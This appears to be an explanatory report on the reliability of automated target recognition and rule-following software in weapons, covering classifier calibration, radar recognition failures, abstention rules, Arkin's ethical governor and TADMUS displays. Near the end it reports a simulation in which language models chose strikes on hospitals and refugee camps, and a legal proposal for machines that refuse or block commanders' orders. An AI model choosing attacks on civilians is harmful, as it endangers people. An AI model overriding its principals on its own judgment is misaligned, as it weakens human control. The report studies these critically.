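A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of the objects it labels with a score of 90 percent, 90 percent should really have that label. Producing the scores with a softmax function does not guarantee this. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) states, for astronomy, that a low measured calibration error, rather than the use of softmax, justifies reading scores as probabilities.

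To measure calibration error, testers sort predictions into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its predictions that were correct. If the average score in a bin is 90 percent but only 60 percent of the predictions are correct, the gap is 30 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

A program can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If 5 aircraft in every 1,000 are hostile, a program that gives every aircraft a 0.5 percent chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish the hostile aircraft from the rest. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Beyond Accuracy*, and add that calibration measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another.

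A classifier can misidentify an object because the object is of a new kind, as with a drone model released last month, because a familiar object appears in new conditions, as with a tank in an unfamiliar landscape, or because the object's appearance does not reveal its status, as with a school in a former barracks. All three could receive the same high score. More training examples would help with the drone and tests in more places would help with the tank, but neither would help with the school.

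### New kinds of object

Military researchers call vehicles outside a program's target list "confusers". In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) tested how well neural networks can reject them in images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can capture the ground in detail at night and through cloud. Ebersole and Zelnio work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

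In one study, researchers trained neural networks to name ten types of vehicle and to respond only weakly to three others, then tested them on further types that were not in the training data. A vehicle that produced a weak enough response counted as unknown. Most of the training images were simulated because real synthetic aperture radar images are expensive. With 250 real images added, a group of 25 networks named the right type 92 percent of the time when it only had to tell the ten target types apart. When it also had to reject unknown vehicles, its overall accuracy fell to 74 percent. Many of the errors were unknown vehicles labelled as one of two particular target types. A more complex way of combining the networks raised overall accuracy to 76 percent.

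Papers on this subject also often report the AUROC, which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen unknown object a higher "strangeness" score than a randomly chosen known one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The group of networks with 74 percent overall accuracy had an AUROC of 0.95, so it looks much better by this measure. Without any real images, the AUROC was 0.80 and the networks named only 35 percent of the target vehicles correctly. A force that has a computer model of an enemy's new vehicle, but no radar images of it, is in roughly that position.

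Ships gave less consistent results. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, used two collections of satellite SAR images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They left each class out of the training data in turn and checked whether six pretrained models could detect it as unknown. Even with the best model for each of the six combinations of collection and omitted class, the AUROC for the softmax score ranged from 0.42 to 0.75. In three of the six it was below 0.5, which means the models tended to be more confident about the omitted type of ship than about the types they were trained on.

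Measuring distance from the known classes usually worked better but was also unreliable. For tankers, it reached an AUROC of 0.88 in one collection and 0.48 in the other. Success in a test with one unknown class is therefore weak evidence that the method will detect another, and a navy cannot choose which unknown ships it encounters.

Drones are a more urgent case because new models appear constantly. In *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026) simulated a radar that uses signals from 5G phone masts to detect the motion of rotor blades or wings. They used five kinds of drone and one class for birds, and left one to three kinds of drone out of training to serve as unknowns. To improve training, they generated extra examples that obeyed the physics of rotors.

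The classifier named the known types correctly 91 to 97 percent of the time. Its AUROC for detecting unknown types was between 0.25 and 0.56, at best slightly better than chance (0.5). The 0.25 came from a test in which a racing drone was the only unknown type, and the classifier usually scored it as more familiar than the types it was trained on.

An air defence crew first needs the program to detect that a drone is unknown, and Kulhandjian and Aslanyan's program could not do this. They still present the method as a success at open-set recognition, because its features sorted different unknown drones into separate groups. The grouping was nearly perfect in the best run with two unknown types, but much weaker with three. It would help an analyst who already had a set of unknown drones to sort.

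In all these tests, researchers chose the unknown objects for convenience. An enemy has a reason to make its equipment look unfamiliar or harmless, so error rates in war could be higher.

### Familiar objects in new conditions

A classifier can also fail on a type of object it was trained to recognize. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) isolates this problem by adding radar images of two familiar vehicle types taken from a steeper angle, which shortens the vehicles' shadows.

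For more than 25 years the usual test of SAR recognition was MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles from the late 1990s. Networks now score about 99 percent on it, so it no longer separates good programs from bad ones. Researchers have also known since 2004 that a program can do well on MSTAR by recognising the ground around each vehicle. Shaya tested this again with a modern network in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), blanking out the middle of every image, vehicle included, and leaving only a narrow frame of background. The network still named the right vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

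ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in five settings, was supposed to be harder. Shaya's network identified the vehicle type correctly 91 percent of the time with the whole image and 63 percent of the time with the vehicle blanked out. Random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

Shaya then trained the network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on vehicles at a factory, in a town and in woodland. Accuracy fell from 97 percent in the familiar settings to 23 percent in the new ones. When the network received only the vehicle, without the background, accuracy in the new settings rose to 31 percent. The background had caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained without it.

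Accuracy also fell when the radar pointed down at an angle that was not in the training data. It averaged 83 to 89 percent at the trained angle, 57 percent at 15 degrees from the nearest trained angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45.

The most practical of Shaya's experiments simulates a military reference library with gaps. The network was trained on 30 of the 40 vehicle types at the test angle and on the other 10 only at an angle 45 degrees away. It identified those 10 correctly 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when its training included no vehicles at the test angle. It misidentified the 10 as one of the other 30 types nearly 90 percent of the time. Random guessing would have done so about 75 percent of the time, so the network had apparently learned to associate the test angle with those 30 types.

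The classifier was right 69 percent of the time about the types in the library, so a user would have had some reason to trust it. Shaya calls the mistakes "confident", though the reported results only count labels and do not include their scores.

Awais and colleagues found a similar collapse when they trained models on one collection of ship images and tested them on the other. One model labelled almost every ship as cargo. It recognised none of the tankers and almost none of the fishing vessels, but its accuracy was still 64 percent because about 64 percent of the ships in the test collection were cargo ships.

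Lehmann and colleagues measured how the scores change when images are degraded. They had 16 image networks sort satellite and aerial pictures by type of scene or land cover, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five levels. On clean pictures the networks were right 84 percent of the time on average, and their scores differed from their accuracy by less than 4 points. Their accuracy fell to 34 percent under medium cloud and 15 percent under the heaviest cloud.

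Nobody could classify land that is completely hidden by cloud, so low accuracy is understandable there, but the networks' confidence scores should have fallen with it and did not. Under the heaviest cloud, confidence and accuracy differed by 32 to 82 points, depending on the network, and confidence was almost always higher.

The usual repairs did little. One, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a constant to make the final scores less extreme. Developers choose the constant using clean pictures, because those are what they have. For networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images, the average gap under medium cloud was 40 points before and after temperature scaling. A different kind of final layer roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean pictures.

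Specialised training did not solve the problem either. Under medium cloud, networks pretrained on ordinary photographs had a gap of 24 points, smaller than the gap for networks specialised for satellite images. Shaya likewise found that a network pretrained on SAR images relied more on the background than one pretrained on photographs. Lehmann and colleagues caution that their photograph and satellite networks also differed in size and design, and that only the last layer of each was retrained. Fuller retraining might do better, and real clouds differ from artificial ones. But a buyer should not assume that a model advertised for satellite or radar images will give lower scores when the image is poor.

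### A sensor pattern stands in for a target

The output of even a perfectly calibrated classifier describes only what an object looks like to a sensor. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, examined the consequences in a 2019 discussion paper on "target profiles". A target profile is the set of conditions under which a weapon that reacts to sensor data will apply force.

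The simplest example is an anti-personnel mine that explodes when something heavier than 10 kilograms presses on it. Its designers intended it for enemy soldiers, but a farmer, a cow or a truck also fits the profile. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms excludes most people on foot, but a bus can set it off as well as an army truck. In the paper's words, a profile is "always only an approximation of intent". The Patriot air defence system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also a profile, and a British Tornado aircraft met them in 2003.

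A narrow target profile misses some real targets, while a broad one also covers objects that are not targets, so anyone using a broad profile has to control where the weapon operates. Article 36 describes a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. On a road with both military and civilian traffic, its chance of hitting a military vehicle depends largely on how many civilian vehicles are there. The paper argues that a commander must know everything the profile covers, including objects nobody meant to attack.

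A commander can easily understand a weight of 10 kilograms, but a learned profile is spread over millions of numbers, and the patterns that trigger it may mean nothing to a person. Shaya's results show how much a profile can differ from what its name suggests. The MSTAR network partly recognised the field that the T-72 tanks were standing in, but nobody would think to mention this when telling a commander that it recognised T-72s.

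Delegates at international talks have suggested giving weapons profiles of things to spare, so that a weapon would switch itself off if it detected an ambulance, for example. Article 36 objects that the law presumes objects to be civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas such a weapon would protect only those that matched a stored pattern. Civilians would have to make themselves recognisable. The objection is strong if the weapon treats everything else as a target, but weaker if the profile of protected things adds a check to an already strict target profile.

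A profile can include only features that the sensor can detect. At Minab, a classifier might have detected the painted sports field, but a school without one could have looked like any other building near the base. The evidence needed to identify such objects is usually in another source, such as a flight plan, a business listing or an analyst's note.

In a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) asked states to restore its proposed restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, and to prohibit target profiles that represent people. The restriction would narrow the gap between what a weapon recognises and what it may lawfully attack. The weapon would still have to recognise a tank in unfamiliar surroundings, and the tank might belong to an ally. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that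 the talks ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one.

### Twenty-five alarms for five attackers

Suppose an air defence network follows 1,000 tracks, of which 5 are hostile. Its software detects 98 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

- **Correct alarms:** 98 percent of 5 is 4.9.
- **False alarms:** 2 percent of 995 is 19.9.

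The software therefore raises about 25 alarms, of which about 5 are correct. A track that triggers an alarm has a 20 percent chance of being hostile, even though the software misclassifies only 2 percent of either kind of track. As with the aircraft that ignored the ship's radio calls, this is because attackers are so rare.

The maker could truthfully advertise this software as 98 percent accurate, but a program that called every track harmless would be 99.5 percent accurate and miss every attacker. For this reason, Awais and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on each class so that good results on a large class cannot hide failure on a small one. On that measure, the software scores 98 percent and the program that calls every track harmless scores 50 percent. A crew cannot tell from either figure how many of its alarms are false, because that also depends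 on how rare attackers are.

For half of the alarms to be right, the software could wrongly flag at most about 0.5 percent of the harmless tracks. For nine in ten to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 0.05 percent, or one in 1,800. None of the recognition experiments above came close to that rate. Unfamiliar conditions increase the false-alarm rate. If bad weather or a new type of airliner raised it from 2 to 10 percent, there would be about 104 alarms, and still only 5 of them would be for attackers.

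Treating the original 25 alarms as identifications is dangerous, but they are still useful as a list of tracks to examine. The software has ruled out 975 other tracks, and it would miss only one attacker in 50.

### When to hand the case to a person

A classifier abstains when it declines to give a label and passes the case on. Chow's rule, from 1970, sets out when it should abstain, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for an error and a smaller amount c for abstaining, the classifier should give a label only when its certainty is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it must be more than 80 percent certain.

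In air defence the two errors have different costs. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile. Suppose that a wrongful attack costs 100, a missed attacker costs 50, referring the case to a person costs 5, and a correct decision costs nothing. The units are arbitrary, since only the proportions matter. The expected costs are:

- **Attack:** 100 × (1 − p), because the attack is wrong whenever the track is not hostile.
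- **Hold fire:** 50 × p, because holding fire is wrong whenever the track is hostile.
- **Refer:** 5, whatever p is.

Referral has a lower expected loss than holding fire if 50 × p is more than 5, so if p is above 0.10. It has a lower expected loss than attacking if 100 × (1 − p) is more than 5, so if p is below 0.95. The program should therefore refer every track with p between 0.10 and 0.95.

Referral takes time, and a delay can be dangerous. If the delay raises the expected loss from referral to 20, the same calculation makes referral the best choice when p is between 0.40 and 0.80. Attacking and holding fire have the same expected loss, about 33, when 100 × (1 − p) equals 50 × p, which happens when p is two-thirds. For any other value of p, one of them has a lower expected loss, so referral is never the best choice if its expected loss is more than about 33.

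| Cost of referral | Hold fire | Refer to a person | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | p below 0.10 | p from 0.10 to 0.95 | p above 0.95 |
| 20 | p below 0.40 | p from 0.40 to 0.80 | p above 0.80 |
| More than 33 | p below 0.67 | Never | p above 0.67 |

The missile battery in the earlier example had a track with a 40 percent chance of being hostile. If the penalty for referring the track to a person is 5, the program should refer it. If the penalty is 20, referring and holding fire are equally good, and if it is higher than 20, the program should hold fire.

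In the table, the probability required for an attack also falls from 95 percent to 67 percent as time runs out, although nobody has learned anything new about the track. At 67 percent, one attack in three would hit something that was not hostile. That might pass Norway's test, but it would hardly pass the stricter one that France and Spain apply. Commanders can prevent this by setting a minimum for p that stays the same however little time is left. The program would then hold fire on any track below the minimum that it had no time to refer, and the force would accept that some attackers get through.

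#### Whose costs

The rule assumes that people have agreed on the costs. The figures above make a wrongful attack twice as bad as a missed attacker, but the commander of an aircraft carrier might reverse those two figures. With the cost of referral still at 5, the program would then attack above a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.95. With no time for referral, it would attack above 0.33, and most of the tracks just above that threshold would be harmless.

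If nobody can agree on how bad each outcome would be, designers can limit how often the program abstains. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) takes this approach, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses a related version in which the program must classify a fixed share of cases. This suits a team that can examine only a limited number of tracks an hour. But on a busy night, the limit would force the program to decide doubtful cases that it would have referred to the team on a quieter night.

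#### Whether the scores can carry the rule

The rule also assumes that p is a real probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* relaxes this requirement, because the program only has to place p on the correct side of each threshold. If the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.95, reporting 0.6 for a track that should be at 0.3 does not change the decision, but reporting 0.97 for a track that should be at 0.7 turns a referral into an attack.

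Overconfidence produces this error and is worst in unfamiliar conditions, where a crew most needs a threshold on the score to work. Lehmann and colleagues tested the effect on abstention by letting their networks decline the 10 percent of pictures with the lowest scores. On clean pictures, this improved accuracy on the rest. As cloud or noise increased, the improvement shrank to nothing, and for a few networks abstaining made the results slightly worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found the same tendency in other kinds of image, including cancer scans from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data.

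#### Whether the person does better

Setting the referral cost at a fixed 5 assumes that the person is never wrong. If the person instead gets 10 percent of cases wrong, whichever decision is correct, referral costs 5 plus a tenth of what the errors would cost, and the range for referral shrinks from 0.10–0.95 to about 0.27–0.89. If the person sees only the program's picture and score, and agrees with the score every time, referral adds a delay and prevents no errors. Experiments are needed to measure how well people decide referred cases, but the arithmetic already shows that they need time and some evidence the program did not have.

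#### Other reasons to refer

Since scores fail in unfamiliar conditions, a program can use other signs of unfamiliarity to decide when to refer a case to a person. For radar images, Shaya proposes a simple rule based on viewing angle. The system always has the angle from which it took an image, so it can compare that angle with the closest one in the library for each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Shaya did not test the rule, but it does not require a better network and would address the library gaps in the experiment. It would not detect a vehicle that is missing from the library.

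Software can also detect a general change in the data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared methods that examine a whole window of images with methods that check each image separately. The window methods generally detected changes better but took longer. Analysts checking a target list before a war have time for these slower methods, but a missile crew would usually have to use the faster, weaker ones. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, still lists reliable uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar objects among the tasks for future research.

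A familiar-looking building in a clear picture triggers none of these checks, even if it has become a school. If its label had an expiry date, the system would still refer the building to a person once that date had passed.

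## Writing the rules into software: from the ethical governor to language models

A programmer can write a threshold or an expiry date exactly, but much of the law of war and the ROE is less precise. Researchers have nevertheless tried to put those rules into software. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an armed robot with an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the weapons and the software that proposes attacks. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The US Army's research office paid for the work. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype and its trial on a simulated drone.

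### How the governor decides

The governor stores each rule as a short record with an English text, a source, a logical formula and a mark showing whether the rule is active for this mission. Every rule is either a prohibition, which comes from the laws of war or the ROE, or an obligation, which comes from the mission's ROE. When the robot's control software proposes an attack, the governor lets it through only if it passes four tests:

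1. The sensor software has identified the target with at least the certainty fixed before the mission.
2. No active prohibition applies.
3. At least one obligation applies, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".
4. Some combination of weapon and aim point keeps the expected civilian harm within a limit, which rises with the target's importance.

Otherwise the governor blocks the attack and reports which rule stood in the way.

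Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that legal permission is not enough, and that a robot should use lethal force only where its orders require it. By default, the governor would therefore block an attack on an object that matches nothing in the orders, whereas under weapons free an unidentified aircraft is a permitted target. But the governor would enforce loose orders too. If a commander wrote weapons free as an obligation to engage every aircraft not identified as friendly, an unrecognised airliner would meet that obligation, and only the certainty test might still protect it.

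### A convoy beside a hospital

In one test, the simulated drone finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it is allowed to attack. A hospital stands to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. The rules don't prohibit attacking the convoy itself, and the order to engage convoys creates an obligation to attack it.

The governor then searches for a way to attack, starting with the most effective weapon, a 500-pound guided bomb. The bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 20 percent for a Hellfire missile. The researchers made up these figures for the test. The governor rejects every aim point that would damage the hospital, because a rule prohibits damaging hospitals, and every one that would damage the apartments, because too many people would die. It finds a point that spares both buildings but may kill the people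 in the taxi. The researchers had rated the importance of targets in this area 2 out of 5, which permits "low" collateral damage, so the governor allows the drone to drop the bomb.

The software handles the geometry well, but people decided beforehand how much a convoy was worth and that a taxi's passengers counted as "low" damage. They turned the legal weighing of civilian harm against military advantage into a table with five rows and four columns.

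The other test shows how a rule can change when it is translated into code. The drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery and holds fire, as American forces did in a similar case in Afghanistan in 2006. The English text of the rule forbids attacks on cultural property, but the formula blocks an attack on any identified target near a cultural landmark, and the program counts a cemetery as one. Whoever wrote the formula extended the rule from the property to its surroundings, and someone also had to decide what distance counts as "near". Arkin and colleagues recognise that those who translate ROE into code carry "great responsibility" for the result.

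### Two people to fire, one to stop

A companion program, the responsibility advisor, requires the operator to accept the rules before a mission. The operator reads and confirms each obligation, reviews any prohibition that has changed since training, and types their name to take responsibility.

The advisor also manages overrides. To fire when the governor has refused, two people must send separate coded authorisations, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The program first displays each prohibition they would violate, and the operator must tick each one off. The program then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator can stop an attack immediately, without these steps. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out the override to fire, so that the system can err only by not firing.

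Their published logic has a flaw, however. It uses a single override signal, which reverses whatever the governor has decided. If an operator uses it to stop a permitted attack and the target then drives up to a hospital, the governor will re-evaluate the evidence and change its output to "do not fire". If the override is still on, it will turn that output into permission to fire. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software required both authorisations again each time the governor's output changed. Separate signals for "stop" and "fire anyway" would be safer.

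An experimenter tested the advisor by posing as an inexperienced user, and the program displayed the correct rules. The test did not measure whether reading and ticking the rules helps operators make better decisions.

### The contested judgments come first

The main objection to the governor is that it leaves out the hardest step, identifying the target. Its formulas contain terms such as "TargetDiscriminated", and whatever sets that term to "true" must already have identified the target. Arkin and colleagues call accurate discrimination "a major assumption of this research".

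This assumption failed in several of the incidents above. A governor connected to the Patriot battery in 2003 would have received a missile symbol for the Tornado. At Minab it would have received an entry for a military building from the target database, so a rule protecting schools would not have applied. Requiring high certainty helps only if the sensor software reports low certainty when it is wrong, and classifiers often fail to do so in unfamiliar conditions.

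Arkin replies that machines need only do better than soldiers. Lecture slides from Tufts University quote him as not believing that a robot could be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield". Routledge, which publishes his book on the subject, describes the aim as robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity". In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he expects this because a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when unsure of a target. It also feels no anger or fear, and it can combine more information in the time available. He also cites the *Vincennes* and argues that developers can build robots that are not prone to scenario fulfilment.

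The *Vincennes* case only partly supports his argument. The ship's computers had the right altitude, but a governor could still have relied on the false F-14 report and the commanders' instruction to treat tracks from Iran as assumed enemies. The argument about self-sacrifice works for an unmanned vehicle watching a truck whose status is uncertain. It is much weaker for a ship's air defences, because sailors could die if the software waits too long.

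Arkin's reasons are also predictions, and testing them would mean measuring how often people and machines make mistakes in the same situations. In 2017 he thought this kind of technology was probably a decade or two from battlefield use. He told the technology writer Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use his design.

### Which rules a machine can read

Arkin acknowledges in the UNODA chapter that ethical rules are usually abstract and often conflict, and that their terms change meaning with context. Some ROE avoid these problems because they concern places or numbers. For example, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School wrote software that checks an undersea vehicle's mission against its constraints as the mission runs and keeps the vehicle out of forbidden areas.

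Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a strike that planners expected to kill 30 civilians reportedly needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. A program can easily compare a casualty estimate with 30, but producing the estimate is much harder because it depends on who is in the target building.

A programmer using the governor's format could not encode "imminent" directly as a place or a number, and would need a term such as "HostileIntentDemonstrated", defined through stand-ins such as speed and silence. The program would contain no vague words because the programmer would have settled their meaning months before the code was used. Arkin avoids much of this difficulty by denying the robot any right of self-defence. The difficulty returns if the robot has to protect soldiers before an attack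 on them has begun.

The governor settles conflicts between rules by checking prohibitions first, so an order not to fire always overrides an order to fire. This is predictable and protects objects whose identity is in doubt, but it could also stop a ship from defending itself. The governor records where each rule came from but does not use that information, so an active prohibition from a junior officer would override a general's order to attack.

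One advantage of explicit rules is that people can inspect them. British researchers have gone further and used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a given property, to check that an unmanned aircraft's software chooses the most ethical plan available to it. Such a proof covers the program's reasoning, but not whether the rules are right or whether the aircraft on the screen is labelled correctly.

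### A machine that questions an order

Arkin thought a robot should refuse an unethical order. In 2021 two legal scholars, Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, extended this to a machine that checks people's orders. They argue that the duty to take precautions may one day require commanders to use such machines. Their "robot rules of engagement" have four stages:

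1. **Authentication:** the machine checks that the order is genuine.
2. **Basic law:** it checks continuously that the target is military, that civilian harm would not be excessive, and that the attacker has taken feasible precautions.
3. **Wider rules:** it compares the order with other treaties, military manuals and ROE, and looks for motives such as revenge.
4. **Response:** it lets the order proceed or refuses it.

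A machine can refuse an order at three levels of severity. It can tell the commander about the problem and accept a similar order afterwards, reject the order but allow similar ones, or reject the order and block similar ones in future. For a nuclear launch, Grimal and Pollard prefer the mildest form, which works as a warning and leaves the decision with people.

They test the scheme on a vague order to obtain information "by any means necessary". The machine should first ask what the commander means. If it cannot, it should read the order as limited by law and refuse to torture anyone. Looser ROE would not change the answer, because treaties outrank national doctrine. This settles a conflict between an order and the law, but not one between two genuine, lawful orders, such as one to defend a ship and another to hold fire.

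Countries also differ on when a soldier should disobey. According to Grimal and Pollard, American soldiers may refuse only clearly unlawful orders, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. They leave dignity out of their own test because it is too hard to quantify. "Imminent" is hard to quantify for similar reasons, but they offer no method for quantifying it. They assume a future machine that can reason like a military lawyer and seems conscious at first sight. Their proposal describes what such a machine should do, but not how to build it.

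Grimal and Pollard's claims about past shootdowns are weak. They suggest that their system might have detected the IFF signal from Iran Air 655, but the *Vincennes* did receive the airliner's Mode 3 code, which cannot distinguish a civil aircraft from a military one. Their suggestion that the system might have saved flight 752 is more plausible, because the operator fired without the approval his procedures required, and a machine programmed with those procedures could have blocked the launch. However, that check belongs to the third stage, and in their example of a fighter pilot in combat, they accept that there may be no time for it. The same exception would remove the check from most air defence engagements.

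### Language models in a simulated war

A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can accept ROE as people write them, without anyone first turning them into formulas. Drinkall, at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how three such models behave when choosing targets: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

In each simulation, six copies of one model governed six fictional countries for 14 days after one country had invaded another. Each day, every country could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list ranged from peace talks to air strikes and included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as power stations and ports, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, with ten set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern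 Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Chance of a civilian strike on a given day, days 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 13% |

LLaMA was significantly more likely than the other two models to choose at least one civilian strike, but only LLaMA and Gemini differed significantly in the number of civilian strikes they chose. The region made no clear difference to civilian strikes. All three models chose more civilian strikes as the war went on. Across the models, the chance of one on a given day rose from 2.5 percent in the first four days to 25 percent in the last five.

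These strikes were a small share of all actions, though still far too many under a rule that allows none. Six countries with three actions a day could take 252 actions in a simulation, so even LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes would be about 1.4 percent of the maximum.

Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths expected from each dual-use or civilian strike by averaging the deaths in three of the deadliest real attacks on that kind of target. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 early in the war to 27.7 late in the war. These estimates are weaker evidence than the counts, because the method deliberately uses extreme cases and the paper gives refugee camps a value of 86 in one table and 64 in another.

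### What the simulation can support

The study gives good reason not to rely on an ordinary language model alone to avoid civilian targets, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a military system would recommend one. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges. The prompt told the models to treat their decisions as having real consequences, but it also mentioned "simulated resources", which suggested that the scenario was a game. The study also had no human comparison group.

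The models also did not have to identify anything. The list described the refugee camp strike as one "causing extensive civilian harm", so a model that chose it had the correct label. A simple filter in the style of Arkin's governor could have removed the five civilian options and cut civilian strikes to zero in every simulation. The same filter would have let the Minab strike through, because its planners apparently did not have the correct label.

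These results may not hold for newer models. Gemini and LLaMA differed almost fourfold in civilian strikes under identical conditions, so a 2026 model could do much better or worse than either. Claude, the language model in Maven, was not among the three tested. Drinkall adapted the simulation from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which measured escalation. He also discusses a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues, which tested whether models refuse plainly unlawful orders. Both studies are relevant, but neither repeats the targeting experiment.

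The study also does not show how well a language model follows ROE, because the published prompts contain none. Given the rules and a description of an approaching aircraft, a model could assess whether the threat was "imminent" and explain its answer, taking into account details that no programmer had foreseen. But the word would have no fixed meaning, and the answer might change with the phrasing of the question or from one run to the next. If two orders conflicted, the model would resolve the conflict in a way that an operator could not inspect. A prompt could specify which order takes priority, but the model might not always follow that instruction.

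A language model's explanation would be limited evidence of how it reached its answer, because the model writes a plausible justification that may not match what produced its choice. The governor, by contrast, can identify the rule that blocked an attack. Drinkall's study required models to justify each day's actions in fewer than 30 words but did not analyse the justifications. A more direct test would be to give a model the same radar track and ROE many times in different words and count how often its answer changed.

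### Several programs called "AI"

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about military AI go wrong because a criticism of one kind of system may not apply to another. They adopt a definition of AI that includes the ability to learn from data. Arkin's governor would hardly qualify, since it applies rules that people wrote. The image classifier that identifies its targets would qualify, as would a language model and, if built, Grimal and Pollard's robot lawyer.

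One product can contain several of these. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir system that gathers data from satellites, radars and social media. It uses trained models to recognise objects in images, language software to search text and answer questions, and user-written rules to trigger alerts. If it wrongly flagged a building, the image model might have misclassified a school as a barracks, the language software might have misread a report, or a user might have written too broad a rule. More training images might correct the first error but not the other two. Anyone could find the bad rule by reading it.

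## Decision aids tested on people

Handing a doubtful case to a person helps only if that person decides it better than the software would. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme to study how crews make such decisions and whether better displays could help. In the 1990s its researchers built an experimental display and tested it with experienced officers in simulated combat centres. More recent experiments have examined what people do when an AI adviser gives them the wrong answer.

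### How crews went wrong in the simulator

The Navy's researchers began by watching officers use the existing displays in simulated missions close to a coast, with many ambiguous tracks and little time. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that the officers mostly worked by recognition. They compared events with situations they had met before in 87 percent of the exchanges about what was going on, and tried to construct a new explanation for the evidence in only 12 percent. When they chose an action, they nearly always picked a tactic that the rules of engagement prescribed for that kind of situation.

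Recognition is fast, but it relies on memory, which fails under stress. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033. They remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one aircraft's past behaviour to another. Some kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned afterwards, or judged it on old intelligence and on what similar tracks had done. The *Vincennes* crew had made several of these mistakes, and other experienced crews made them too in the simulator.

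Most of the errors, however, were failures to act. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) describes crews that neglected to take defensive measures or steps that the ROE required. A display that only made officers more hesitant would have led to more of these failures.

### A display that gives reasons

The software's designers chose a status display, which shows a captain what is known about the situation, over a command display, which gives an instruction such as "engage". Officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire. Hutchins and colleagues cite earlier research in which people understood the state of a system more accurately with a status display, because they did not have to work backwards from an instruction to the reasons for it.

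The version that crews tested had these main parts:

| Part | What it shows | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Current course, speed, altitude and other data on one track | Misremembering figures |
| Track history | A graph of the track's past movement, with the weapon ranges of both sides | Recalling a climb as a descent |
| Response manager | A bar for each action due, marking the earliest and latest useful moment | Forgetting to act |
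| Basis for assessment | Evidence for an identity, evidence against it, and the assumptions it needs | Clinging to a first impression |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares showing which measurements fit a known threat | Overlooking a poor match |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks and recent changes in them | Fixing on one track |

On the response manager, a pointer moves along the bars as the aircraft approaches, and colours mark the actions the crew has already taken. The software prompts the crew to act but does not carry out the actions itself.

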